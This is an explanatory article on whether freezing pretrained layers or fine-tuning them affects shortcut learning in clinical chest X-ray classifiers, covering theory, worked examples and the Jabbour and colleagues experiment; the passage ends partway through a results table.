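# Freezing layers and shortcut learning when pretrained networks are adapted for clinical prediction

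## Transfer learning, frozen layers and shortcuts

Transfer learning means adapting a neural network trained for one task, the source task, to another, the target task. It is common in medicine because labelled clinical data are scarce. A hospital may have a thousand chest X-rays with a confirmed cause of breathing failure, which is too few to train a large network from scratch. Networks pretrained on millions of photographs or hundreds of thousands of X-rays, however, are easy to obtain. A foundation model is a network pretrained on broad data for reuse across many tasks.

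Anyone adapting such a network must decide how much of it to change. Full fine-tuning updates every layer on the clinical data. Final-layer retraining, also called linear probing, trains a new last layer and keeps the others frozen. The choice affects how accurate the network can become. It may also affect whether the network predicts a disease from signs of that disease or from something that happened to accompany it in the training data, such as the make of the scanner.

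### The two training problems

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, write a classification network as two functions, one inside the other:

prediction = f(e(X; θ); w)

Here X is the input, say an X-ray image. The encoder e comprises all layers except the last, and θ stands for its weights. It turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The final layer f, with weights w, combines the features into a probability. In DenseNet-121, a network design that many chest X-ray studies use, the encoder puts out 1,024 features, h₁ to h₁₀₂₄, and the final layer computes

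f(h; w) = σ(w₀ + w₁h₁ + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Training needs patients with known outcomes yᵢ (1 for disease, 0 for none) and a loss L, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the prediction moves away from the outcome. Write θ₀ for the encoder weights that pretraining produced. Final-layer retraining then solves

minimise over w: Σᵢ L(f(e(Xᵢ; θ₀); w), yᵢ)

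and full fine-tuning, which starts from θ₀ but may leave it, solves

minimise over θ and w: Σᵢ L(f(e(Xᵢ; θ); w), yᵢ)

When the encoder is frozen at θ₀, each patient's features stay the same throughout training, so training only fits an ordinary logistic regression with 1,024 predictors. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes this as a logistic regression on "deep features". Full fine-tuning also changes the features.

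Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, count 6,963,081 parameters in their DenseNet-121. A final layer with one output has 1,025 (a weight for each feature and the constant w₀). Full fine-tuning thus adjusts nearly 6,800 times as many parameters as training only the final layer, often on the same few hundred or few thousand patients. Partial fine-tuning lies in between. For instance, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, froze all of a DenseNet-121 except its last block of layers and the final layer.

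Full fine-tuning can produce every predictor that final-layer retraining can, because it could leave θ at θ₀. If the pretrained encoder has no feature for an enlarged heart, only full fine-tuning can learn one. But full fine-tuning can also learn a feature for an irrelevant object that happens to be common among the sick patients in the training set.

### Skew, spurious features and shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. Skew in clinical data can lead models to learn such rules. Jabbour and colleagues define skew as a difference in how common the outcome is between patients with and without some attribute.

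In their example, clinical protocols at one hospital might produce a dataset in which patients with pacemakers are disproportionately likely to have heart failure. An enlarged heart is a core feature because it reflects the disease, while a pacemaker is a spurious feature because its link to heart failure in this dataset need not hold elsewhere.

| Invented hospital, 1,000 patients | Heart failure | No heart failure |
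|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 160 | 40 |
| No pacemaker | 160 | 640 |

The rule that patients with a pacemaker have heart failure and other patients don't is correct for 800 of these 1,000 patients, and a network can apply it without any information about the heart. At a second hospital with the same number of pacemakers, but where 30% of patients have heart failure whether or not they have a pacemaker, the rule is correct for 620 of 1,000. Predicting that nobody there has heart failure would be correct for 700.

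Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, created a skew of this kind in real X-rays used to train networks to predict an enlarged heart. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is chance. When every training image with an enlarged heart also showed a pacemaker, the network reached 0.98 on test images with the same skew and 0.58 on balanced ones. A network trained on balanced data did worse on the skewed test images, at 0.72, but better on the balanced ones, at 0.73.

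Some skew is harmless. Older adults have a higher risk of pneumonia, so a network that takes account of age is more accurate and, as Jabbour and colleagues point out, may keep that advantage at another hospital. A correlation that holds in every hospital helps predict who gets ill, and relying on it will not cause a model to fail on transfer.

A correlation can hold in every hospital's archive and still be absent among the patients the model is supposed to help. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest tube, so tubes and collapsed lungs appear together in X-ray archives everywhere. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could detect the tube, pass tests at many hospitals, and then miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has not yet been given a tube. To be useful, a correlation has to hold for patients at the time the model is used.

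### A shortcut in a pneumonia model

The same 2018 study by Zech and colleagues is one of the clearest cases with naturally occurring skew. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images had the diagnosis, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The network trained on both sources reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images pooled from both, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

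Much of the higher figure came from telling the hospitals apart. The same network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. A model that ranked patients by hospital alone, without using the images, scored 0.861 on the pooled test set.

To isolate the cause, the researchers drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With a 5% rate at both, the network scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score on the training hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are rough because the data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

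Shortcut learning remains a concern in recent work. In 2025 Sourget and colleagues trained networks on whole chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and tested them on altered copies. For all five diagnoses, the networks did better with the lungs blacked out than with only the lungs visible. Some of this difference could be legitimate, because the heart lies outside the lung mask and fluid around the lungs can show at the mask's edge. That explanation is harder to accept for pneumonia, which is an infection of the lungs themselves.

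### How researchers measure reliance

A network encodes a feature if one can read the feature from the network's list of numbers, and it relies on the feature if changing the feature changes the prediction. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the source of an image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The images therefore carry clear information about their source, but this result alone doesn't show that a pneumonia model uses that information. The experiment with altered pneumonia rates was needed to test that.

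The most common measure of reliance on a shortcut is indirect. It compares AUROC for the outcome on skewed test data with AUROC on test data without the skew. In the invented example, the pacemaker rule scores 0.72 at the first hospital and 0.5 at the second. A drop like this shows that something failed to transfer, but not what. Weng and colleagues note that if pacemakers and text markers tend to appear on the same X-rays, AUROC cannot show which of them is the shortcut. The drop may also have a cause other than a shortcut, such as milder disease or looser labelling at the new site.

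A model whose performance doesn't drop on outside data may still rely on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in outside data as in data from the original source, so a COVID-19 model that exploited either could appear sound at a new hospital where the same correlations held.

Another approach is to score the same predictions against both the outcome and the spurious attribute. Jabbour and colleagues compute an AUROC for each, using test patients among whom the two are unrelated. A network that has taken the shortcut scores high for the attribute and low for the outcome. The two must be unrelated because a network can otherwise score high for the attribute without using it. At the first hospital in the invented example, a flawless detector of heart failure would have an AUROC of 0.80 for pacemakers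 without relying on them, because patients with heart failure there so often have one.

Even on suitable test data, a high score is ambiguous. If heart size rises with age in healthy people too, a prediction based on heart size alone will track age. The measure also needs enough patients with the attribute, and Jabbour and colleagues had too few patients with pacemakers.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy in the group where it does worst, after the test patients are divided by outcome and attribute, here into four groups. The pacemaker rule is 80% accurate overall at the invented hospital but 0% accurate for heart failure patients without a pacemaker. To use this measure, somebody must think of the attribute beforehand and label it for every test patient. The groups that reveal a shortcut also tend to be small, and in a group of 40 patients, one error changes the accuracy by 2.5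 percentage points. A low score may only mean that the group contains harder cases, an objection Weng and colleagues make to all comparisons between patients with and without a suspected shortcut.

Altering the input comes closest to the definition of reliance, because it changes the feature and measures the effect on the prediction. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small left and right markers between COVID-19-positive and negative X-rays. The predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted with the marker, and the shift was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. A pacemaker is harder to remove by hand, so Weng and colleagues used a generative image model to erase it and fill in plausible anatomy. This changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.36 in the network trained under full skew and 0.12 in the one trained on balanced data.

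Editing a suspected shortcut feature in test images can reveal a network's reliance on it even when AUROC does not. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks to detect fluid around the lungs (effusion), using data with increasingly strong correlations between the diagnosis and the X-ray view (front-to-back or back-to-front). They then used a generative model to change the view in each test image. The edit changed 11% of predictions in the network trained without the correlation and 47% in the one trained with the strongest correlation, while AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across all ten.

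The edit altered 11% of predictions even in the unskewed networks, so it may be altering more than it should. When Xing and colleagues checked their generator, a separate classifier recovered the original effusion status from only 73% of images after a change of view, although part of that shortfall may be the classifier's own error. Their method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the attributes and the image, an assumption they consider likely to fail in real data. Weng and colleagues add that a generator can itself learn the correlation under test and remove signs of disease along with the pacemaker. Cruder edits also leave artefacts, such as the outline of a blacked-out lung, which still shows the lung's shape. The change in predictions is therefore more useful for comparing networks under the same edit than as an absolute measure of reliance.

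### Where the skew enters

The encoder and the final layer can be trained on different data. Each can learn from skewed or balanced data, which gives four cases. Data are "balanced" here if the outcome is equally common with and without the attribute. Researchers can balance a dataset by discarding patients from over-represented combinations of outcome and attribute, or by repeatedly sampling patients from rare combinations, as Müller and Berens (2026) did in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*.

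| | Final layer trained on skewed data | Final layer trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoder trained on skewed data** | The usual result of full fine-tuning on skewed data. Retraining the final layer on the same data gives no reason to expect improvement. | Final-layer retraining could help, provided the encoder still carries the core features. |
| **Encoder trained on unskewed data** | Final-layer retraining could help, provided the frozen features carry the core features and make the spurious one hard to use. | No skew to exploit. The choice between freezing and fine-tuning turns on accuracy and cost. |

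Retraining only the final layer could thus reduce reliance on a shortcut in two of the four situations. In the first, the encoder is skewed but the final layer is trained on balanced data. The spurious feature may still be present among the 1,024 numbers, but giving it weight no longer lowers the loss. Deep feature reweighting works on this principle. In the second, the encoder is unskewed but the target task is skewed, which Jabbour and colleagues tested by moving from pneumonia to heart failure. Any protection then has to come from the frozen features, because the final layer can still lower its loss by using whatever trace of the pacemaker they contain. Full fine-tuning removes this protection, because training all the layers on skewed data moves the network into the top row of the table, however clean the encoder was at the start.

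The rows also depend on the attribute. An encoder may have been trained on data with no skew by pacemaker but a strong skew by age. Large public datasets are seldom free of every skew, and Jabbour and colleagues found that nearly all the diagnostic labels in two of them correlate with the patient's age. Balancing the data for the final layer requires knowing which attribute is causing trouble and having it recorded for each patient. Freezing an encoder requires no such record for the target patients, but it does require some confidence that the source task was free of the same skew.

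## What theory says a final layer can and cannot do

Freezing an encoder preserves any information about pacemakers in its features. Whether a new final layer uses that information as a shortcut depends on how strongly the encoder represents the pacemaker and how closely training fits the layer to the skewed data.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each patient has an outcome y, which is 1 for disease and −1 for no disease. Half the patients have the disease. A core feature c and a spurious feature s also take the values 1 and −1. In the training data, c agrees with y in 85% of patients and s agrees with y in all of them. The frozen encoder outputs two numbers, a·c and b·s, where a and b are the scales at which it represents the two features. The final layer multiplies these by weights w₁ and w₂, adds them, and predicts disease if the sum is positive.

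Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, chooses the weights that minimise

average of (y − w₁·a·c − w₂·b·s)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

Write u = a·w₁ for the contribution of the core feature to the sum, and v = b·w₂ for the contribution of the spurious one. Since w₂ = v/b, the penalty on the spurious contribution is λv²/b². A faint feature (small b) needs a large weight to contribute much, and the penalty makes large weights expensive. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

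(1 + λ/a²)·u + 0.7·v = 0.7

0.7·u + (1 + λ/b²)·v = 1

The 0.7 is the average of c·y in the training data (0.85 − 0.15). It is also the average of c·s, because s always equals y there. With a = 1, the solutions are:

| Scale of s and penalty | Core (u) | Spurious (v) | Accuracy in training data | Accuracy where s is unrelated to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.3, λ = 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 85% | 85% |
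| b = 1.2, λ = 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 100% | 50% |
| any b above 0, λ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

In the top row, the core contribution is larger, so the prediction always follows c. The model loses 15 points of accuracy at the training hospital but keeps its accuracy elsewhere. If full fine-tuning raises b to 1.2, the prediction follows s, and the model performs no better than chance at a hospital where s is uninformative.

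Full fine-tuning would tend to raise b. If training starts from the top row with a and b unfrozen, one small gradient step on the squared error increases b about 23 times as much as a, because s explains more of the remaining error and has the larger weight.

Without a penalty, the final layer uses only s, however small b is, because w₂ can grow to compensate for the weak encoding. The layer has two weights in every row of the table, so the number of weights cannot explain why the model in the top row is protected. Jabbour and colleagues point to the final layer's limited capacity, but the example suggests that limited capacity protects a model only when the shortcut is also weakly encoded and fitting is limited. In a small clinical dataset, the final layer's capacity may not be limited, since a layer with 1,025 weights can usually fit any set of labels for a few hundred patients exactly.

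Stopping training early also limits fitting. If gradient descent starts from zero weights and b = 0.3, the core contribution at first grows nearly eight times as fast as the spurious one. When b = 1.2, the spurious contribution grows about twice as fast as the core one.

The protection in the top row is easily lost. With the same penalty, the prediction switches from following c to following s once b exceeds 0.34. With b still at 0.3, it switches if λ drops below about 0.075. The protection is also incomplete, because the model still relies on s. Flipping s never changes the sign of the sum, but it changes the sum by 0.67, so the model is much less confident when the two features disagree.

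### When a penalty favours the shortcut

Real encoders produce many correlated features, but the same arithmetic applies. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) rewrite the penalty in terms of the directions in which the features vary. This divides the penalty on each direction by that direction's variance, just as the worked example divides λ by b². The penalty therefore discourages the use of low-variance directions more than high-variance ones.

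Even without a penalty, the final layer favours high-variance directions if it can fit every training label, because gradient descent on the logistic loss then approaches the separating rule that achieves a given margin with the smallest weights. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 training cases with a spurious feature that was right 90% of the time and varied on five times the scale of the core feature. When the data also contained many irrelevant noise features, the final layer used the shortcut for most cases and the noise features to memorise the exceptions, so it could fit every training case despite the shortcut's errors.

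A penalty helps in the worked example because the shortcut is the faint feature. Suppose instead that c agrees with y in all training patients, while s agrees with y in 85% of them. Suppose also that the encoder represents the core feature faintly (a = 0.3) and the spurious feature strongly (b = 1.2), as could happen with a subtle sign of disease beside a bright metal device. Without a penalty, the final layer uses only c and is always right. With λ = 0.1, the core feature contributes 0.33 and the spurious feature 0.44, and accuracy falls to 50% where s is unrelated to y.

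Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a general version of this reversal. In their model, the outcome is a linear function of the core features plus independent noise, so the spurious features add no information about the outcome once the core features are known. With many more training cases than features, unpenalised regression learns almost no spurious correlation, while a penalty introduces some. They also show that the penalty with the lowest error on new data from the same source lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases reliance on the spurious features. Choosing the penalty λ by accuracy at the training hospital therefore does not ensure that the model avoids a shortcut.

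An unpenalised final layer uses a spurious feature when that feature improves on the prediction from the core features alone. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes data with perfectly informative core features and imperfect spurious ones as one of the most canonical cases in this literature. Clinical data may not fit this case, because some patients with an enlarged heart do not have heart failure and some diagnostic labels are wrong. A spurious feature can then supply information about the label that the core feature lacks, as in the original example.

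Holstege and colleagues propose whitening, which recombines and rescales the features to make them uncorrelated and give them equal variance. The final layer then no longer favours directions merely because they vary more. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. On MultiNLI, a text benchmark where negation words are the spurious feature, it made no clear difference. In both cases the researchers had already fine-tuned the encoder on the skewed task, so the experiments do not test an untouched pretrained encoder.

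Whitening would also do harm in the original worked example, because it would remove the difference in scale that kept the shortcut out, and the final layer would use only s. In the reversed example, it would restore reliance on c. The method assumes that the high-variance features are the spurious ones, a limitation that Holstege and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital would need some evidence that this assumption holds for its encoder before using the method.

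### Feature distortion

Full fine-tuning can damage a model even when the training data contain no shortcut. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved this for a two-layer linear network in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. The network's encoder is a matrix B, which maps an input x to the features Bx. They assume that one true linear rule holds for both training and test data, and that the pretrained encoder is close to the one needed for this rule. The training inputs vary in only some directions, while the test inputs vary in others too.

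Another invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose the input is two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the outcome is x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is always zero in the training data. The pretrained encoder is perfect and outputs a single feature, 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂. Retraining the final layer gives this feature a weight of 1.41, so the model predicts x₁ + x₂, which is correct for all inputs.

Full fine-tuning, starting from a final-layer weight of zero and taking very small steps, raises the final weight to 0.88 and the encoder's coefficient on x₁ from 0.71 to 1.13. Their product is 1, so the network fits the training data perfectly. The coefficient on x₂ stays at 0.71 because x₂ is zero in every training patient. The network therefore predicts x₁ + 0.62x₂, which is wrong for any patient in whom x₂ is not zero. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change in the encoder's coefficients feature distortion.

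Their proof generalises the example. Training leaves the features unchanged in directions absent from the training data, so the network can predict correctly in those directions only if the final layer comes close to its correct value. A random final layer starts far from that value. Under gradient descent with very small steps, however, a large change in either the final layer or the encoder brings a large change in the other. If the final layer reaches its correct value, the encoder changes so much that the network makes errors on data like the training data; otherwise, the network makes errors on other data.

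With perfect pretrained features, this leaves full fine-tuning with some error on shifted data throughout training, so stopping early cannot remove it. Retraining only the final layer leaves no such error. With imperfect features, full fine-tuning gives a better fit on data that resembles the training data, because it can correct the encoder. Freezing is therefore certain to do better on shifted data only when the pretrained features are good enough.

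As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose retraining the final layer first, then fine-tuning all layers from there. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) shows that the gradient reaching the encoder is multiplied by the final layer's weights, so a random final layer pushes the encoder in arbitrary directions. A fitted final layer leaves less error to correct, so the encoder needs to change less. The formal guarantee covers only perfect pretrained features, for which retraining the final layer alone would suffice.

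Kumar and colleagues also compared the methods on photographs, drawings and satellite images, with ten test sets that differed from the training data. These are average accuracies from 2022:

| Method | Data like the training data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer retraining | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Staged training | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat final-layer retraining on two of the ten shifted sets, both of which closely replicate the training data. Final-layer retraining still had higher average accuracy, 67.1% against 61.3%, even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point, which favours both methods. These results fit the theory, but they do not measure reliance on a shortcut, because the accuracy lost on shifted images could have several causes. The theory also does not include a spurious feature.

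### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, even when more complex features predict it just as well. This bias gives full fine-tuning a second way to fail. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight-line pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In synthetic data with one simple feature and several complex ones, randomising the simple feature cut the AUROC of trained networks to 0.5, while randomising all the complex ones left it at 1.0.

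Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, formally defined simplicity bias and proved that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) examines how a spurious feature competes with the core rule during training. The core rule is an exclusive-or, in which the label depends on whether two inputs match, and the spurious feature is linearly related to the label. The paper proves that the spurious feature eventually suppresses the core rule, and that it is sure to dominate when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

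Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) studied this bias together with feature distortion in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*. They stacked photographs of animals and vehicles on images of handwritten digits. The photograph determined the label, and the matching digit appeared with it in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. All the adapted networks started from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The test used photographs from a different collection paired with random digits, so a network that relied on the digit would do badly.

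| Method | Accuracy with random digits, after 95% correlation in training | After 99% | After 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer retraining | 79% | 79% | 77% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60% | 36% | 27% |
| Staged training | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Training from scratch | 18% | 12% | 11% |

Freezing reduced reliance on the digit without removing it. After training on photographs whose digits perfectly matched their classes, final-layer retraining scored 95% on the new photographs when the digits still matched, 18 points more than with random digits. The difference was 71 points for full fine-tuning. The encoder had learned from photographs, so it probably represented animals and vehicles more strongly than digits, as in the favourable case of the worked example. An encoder pretrained on chest X-rays could represent a pacemaker much more strongly.

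Staged training did best at the weakest correlation but slightly worse than final-layer retraining at the other two. Trivedi and colleagues warn that when the first stage already fits the labels through a simple feature, little error remains in the second stage to make the encoder learn complex ones. Staged training therefore limits distortion more reliably than it prevents a shortcut. The researchers tried three changes to the first stage, such as fitting it on perturbed features. On the stacked images, these changes raised accuracy with random digits by at least 2 points over ordinary staged training. They made little difference on one real image task and helped slightly on another. On a third, a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10, all three changes raised accuracy on shifted photographs by about 2 points, and the best raised accuracy on corrupted images from 69% to 74%.

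### Noise in the core feature

A hospital might also fine-tune the whole network on skewed data and later retrain the final layer on data without the skew. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, ask when the encoder will still hold usable core features at that point. In their model the training data follow

outcome = core signal + core noise

spurious feature = outcome + spurious noise

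At the new hospital the spurious feature is noise alone. Core noise includes mistaken diagnoses and anything else about the outcome that the core feature cannot predict. Let C be the variance of the core noise and S the variance of the spurious noise. A network that minimises its training error then gives the core feature a share of

α = S / (C + S)

and the spurious feature the rest. If the core noise has four times the variance of the spurious noise, the core share is only 0.2.

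Suppose the encoder has blended the two features into one number in these proportions. The new final layer can only rescale that number. Scaling it up to recover the core signal also amplifies the spurious part, which is now pure noise, while keeping it small leaves most of the core signal unused.

Ye and colleagues prove that this trade-off persists when the encoder has several features but fewer than the input has dimensions. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after long training and final-layer retraining is at most 1 + C/S times the best possible error, so it is always less than double the best possible. If the core noise is larger, the error can exceed the best possible by a factor that grows with C/S. The proof assumes a two-layer linear network and unlimited data.

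They tested the prediction by flipping training labels in Waterbirds, where the background disagreed with the label in 5% of training images. The baseline was a final layer retrained on the untouched pretrained encoder. With no flipped labels, first training the encoder on the skewed data improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points over this baseline. With 10% of labels flipped, it reduced accuracy by 5.5 points. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious attribute, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5. The direction of the change agrees with the theory in both datasets, but its size depends on the data.

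The Freeze then Train method prevents training on the labels from changing some of the pretrained features. It takes the directions in which those features vary most, uses them for a quarter of the new encoder's features, and freezes them. The other three quarters come from a second copy of the pretrained network, which is trained on the skewed data. The method then retrains the final layer on data from the setting where the model will be used. With 10% of Waterbirds labels flipped, worst-group accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training followed by the same retraining. With no flipped labels, ordinary training did slightly better, at 95.0% compared with 94.5%.

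In theory, the method approaches the lowest possible error, provided that the core signal lies among the directions of greatest variation. This condition is hard to meet for medical images, because body size and positioning may account for much of the variation between X-rays, and a small tumour for very little.

### Good features, linear networks and clinical data

Kumar and colleagues' theoretical case for freezing assumes that the encoder already holds nearly everything the target task needs. Clinical tasks may not meet that condition, especially if the encoder learned from everyday photographs or the disease is rare. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review of adaptation methods, compared strategies experimentally and found that retraining only the final layer gave the lowest validation AUROC, at 0.595. This is close to chance, which suggests that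 the frozen features lacked important information, although one comparison cannot establish how common this is.

*Optimal Representation Size* (2026) uses a fixed "leakage" term for the error caused by information that a frozen encoder discards. It notes that full fine-tuning could reduce or eliminate this error by changing which directions the encoder keeps.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse an encoder that has all but one of the features the target task needs. Staged training does not reach zero error here. In the first stage, training the final layer changes the weights of the existing features to compensate for the missing one, so the second stage starts from the wrong weights. They prove that training works if the final layer instead learns much faster than the encoder throughout. The existing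 features then stay nearly fixed while the network learns the missing one, and the number of training cases needed does not grow with the number of features already learned.

This result shows that fitting the final layer first is not always enough, and it extends the theory beyond linear networks. But it assumes normally distributed inputs, orthogonal features and no spurious feature, so the missing feature is always a real part of the outcome. In a skewed clinical dataset, the feature that most reduces the remaining error could be a spurious one, such as the pacemaker, and the proof gives no reason to expect the schedule to avoid it.

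Starting conditions matter in simpler networks too. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) derives exact errors for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let such a network both reuse its pretrained features and refine them. Full fine-tuning can therefore behave quite differently depending on the initial weights and learning rate of each layer.

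Clinical encoders are deep and non-linear, so changing their weights to suit the training patients can also change the features of patients unlike them. Under the linear theory, this cannot happen. Kumar and colleagues found partial support for the theory in real networks. Full fine-tuning changed the features of images like the training images more than those of shifted images, and staged training changed both sets of features 10 to 100 times less. Their evidence comes from photographs and concerns feature distortion rather than shortcuts.

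The assumption that one true rule holds for both training and test data may be harder to defend in medicine. Hospitals can differ in how they define or record a diagnosis, so the same X-ray may count as pneumonia at one and not at another. In that case, no fixed final layer can be correct at both hospitals, even with a perfect encoder, and a model may need new labels from the second hospital whether or not it has learned a shortcut.

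## The chest X-ray experiment with deliberately skewed data

Theory does not settle whether a frozen encoder will protect a particular clinical model from a shortcut. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2020. They made a patient attribute match the diagnosis of heart failure exactly in the training data, removed the link from the test data, and compared networks with different pretraining and different numbers of frozen layers. When the attribute was age, AUROC for heart failure rose from 0.66 with ordinary full fine-tuning to 0.84 with their proposed scheme, though freezing accounts for only part of that rise.

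### The patients and the skew

The study covers 1,296 patients who developed acute hypoxemic respiratory failure, a dangerous lack of oxygen in the blood, at one large hospital in 2017 and 2018. Two of the most common causes, pneumonia and heart failure, are hard to tell apart because X-rays and laboratory tests are often inconclusive, and patients often get the wrong treatment at first. For the study, at least two clinicians reviewed each patient's chart and X-ray and rated each diagnosis from 1 (very likely) to 4 (very unlikely). The researchers averaged the ratings and applied a cut-off of 2.5.

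The target task was diagnosing heart failure. The researchers tested five attributes as possible shortcuts: an age of at least 63 (the median), female sex, a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, Black race, and a pacemaker. For each attribute in turn, they discarded patients until the attribute and the diagnosis matched perfectly in the training and validation sets. In the age experiment, every remaining patient with heart failure was 63 or older and every patient without it was younger. In the test set of 111 patients, heart failure was unrelated to any of the five attributes.

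Because heart failure and age match perfectly in the training data, the labels for heart failure are also labels for age. Only the starting weights and the course of training can therefore favour signs of disease over signs of age. The researchers chose the learning rate and momentum by AUROC on a validation set with the same skew, so this choice could not penalise a shortcut either. The experiment tests a worst case, since most hospital data contain some exceptions, such as heart failure patients without a pacemaker. The researchers did not try a weaker skew in the target task.

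The researchers trained separate networks to detect each attribute from X-rays, to check whether the images carry enough information for a shortcut to be possible. They also compared skewed training with training on an unskewed set of similar size, using 1,000 random resamples of the test patients. The last column below gives the share of resamples in which the skewed network did better, which is the p-value they report. The numbers of heart failure cases are estimates from rounded percentages.

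| Attribute | AUROC for detecting it | Patients in skewed training set | Heart failure cases among them | Resamples in which skewed training did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 63 or over | 0.72 | 528 | about 137 | 20% |
| Female sex | 0.96 | 479 | about 62 | 2% |
| BMI 30 or over | 0.91 | 488 | about 59 | 3% |
| Black race | 0.66 | 679 | about 7 | under 1% |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | 757 | about 38 | 70% |

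Skewing the training data by sex or BMI fairly clearly harmed performance. For sex, AUROC for heart failure was 0.81 after unskewed training and 0.66 after skewed training. The harm was uncertain for age, the attribute behind the headline result. There was no sign of harm for pacemakers, the paper's opening example, but the small number of cases makes that result imprecise.

The result for race is hard to interpret. The skewed training set had about 7 heart failure cases and the unskewed one about 13, and a network trained on half as many cases may do worse even if it learns no shortcut. The low score for detecting race is also due more to this cohort, in which only 9% of patients were Black, than to X-rays in general. *Drop the shortcuts*, a 2024 study of medical images, reports an AUROC of 0.948 for detecting race. A race shortcut could therefore be much stronger in a larger dataset.

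The harm from skew is clearer in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two large public collections of chest X-rays. Jabbour and colleagues used pneumonia as the outcome in these collections and tested on 1,000 patients. Matching pneumonia to sex lowered AUROC from 0.78 to 0.53 in MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 in CheXpert. Skewing the data by age also did significant harm in both collections, as did skewing it by marital status and insurance in MIMIC-CXR, the only one that records them. These results are good evidence that networks learn shortcuts from skewed X-rays. But the researchers did not test freezing on these collections, so their evidence for freezing as a remedy comes from a single hospital.

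### Four training schemes

All the networks were DenseNet-121s pretrained on ImageNet. In the baseline scheme, the researchers fine-tuned all layers on the skewed heart failure data. The other three schemes added pretraining on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with 14 labels that software had extracted from radiology reports. The researchers then either fine-tuned all layers on heart failure or froze the encoder and trained only the final layer.

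Their proposed scheme adds a step before freezing, in which they trained all layers to detect pneumonia in patients with respiratory failure, using data where pneumonia was unrelated to the attribute. They reasoned that clinicians look for some of the same signs, such as fluid in the lungs, when considering pneumonia or heart failure. They were still surprised by how well the features transferred, because pneumonia tends to change lung texture on an X-ray, while heart failure shows more in structural changes such as an enlarged heart.

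The table gives AUROC on the 111 test patients. A high score for the attribute suggests a shortcut. The table has no attribute scores for race or pacemakers because the cohort had too few Black patients and too few patients with pacemakers.

| Skewed attribute | AUROC for | ImageNet, all layers | Public X-rays, all layers | Public X-rays, final layer | Public X-rays and pneumonia, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
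| Age | heart failure | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Sex | heart failure | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
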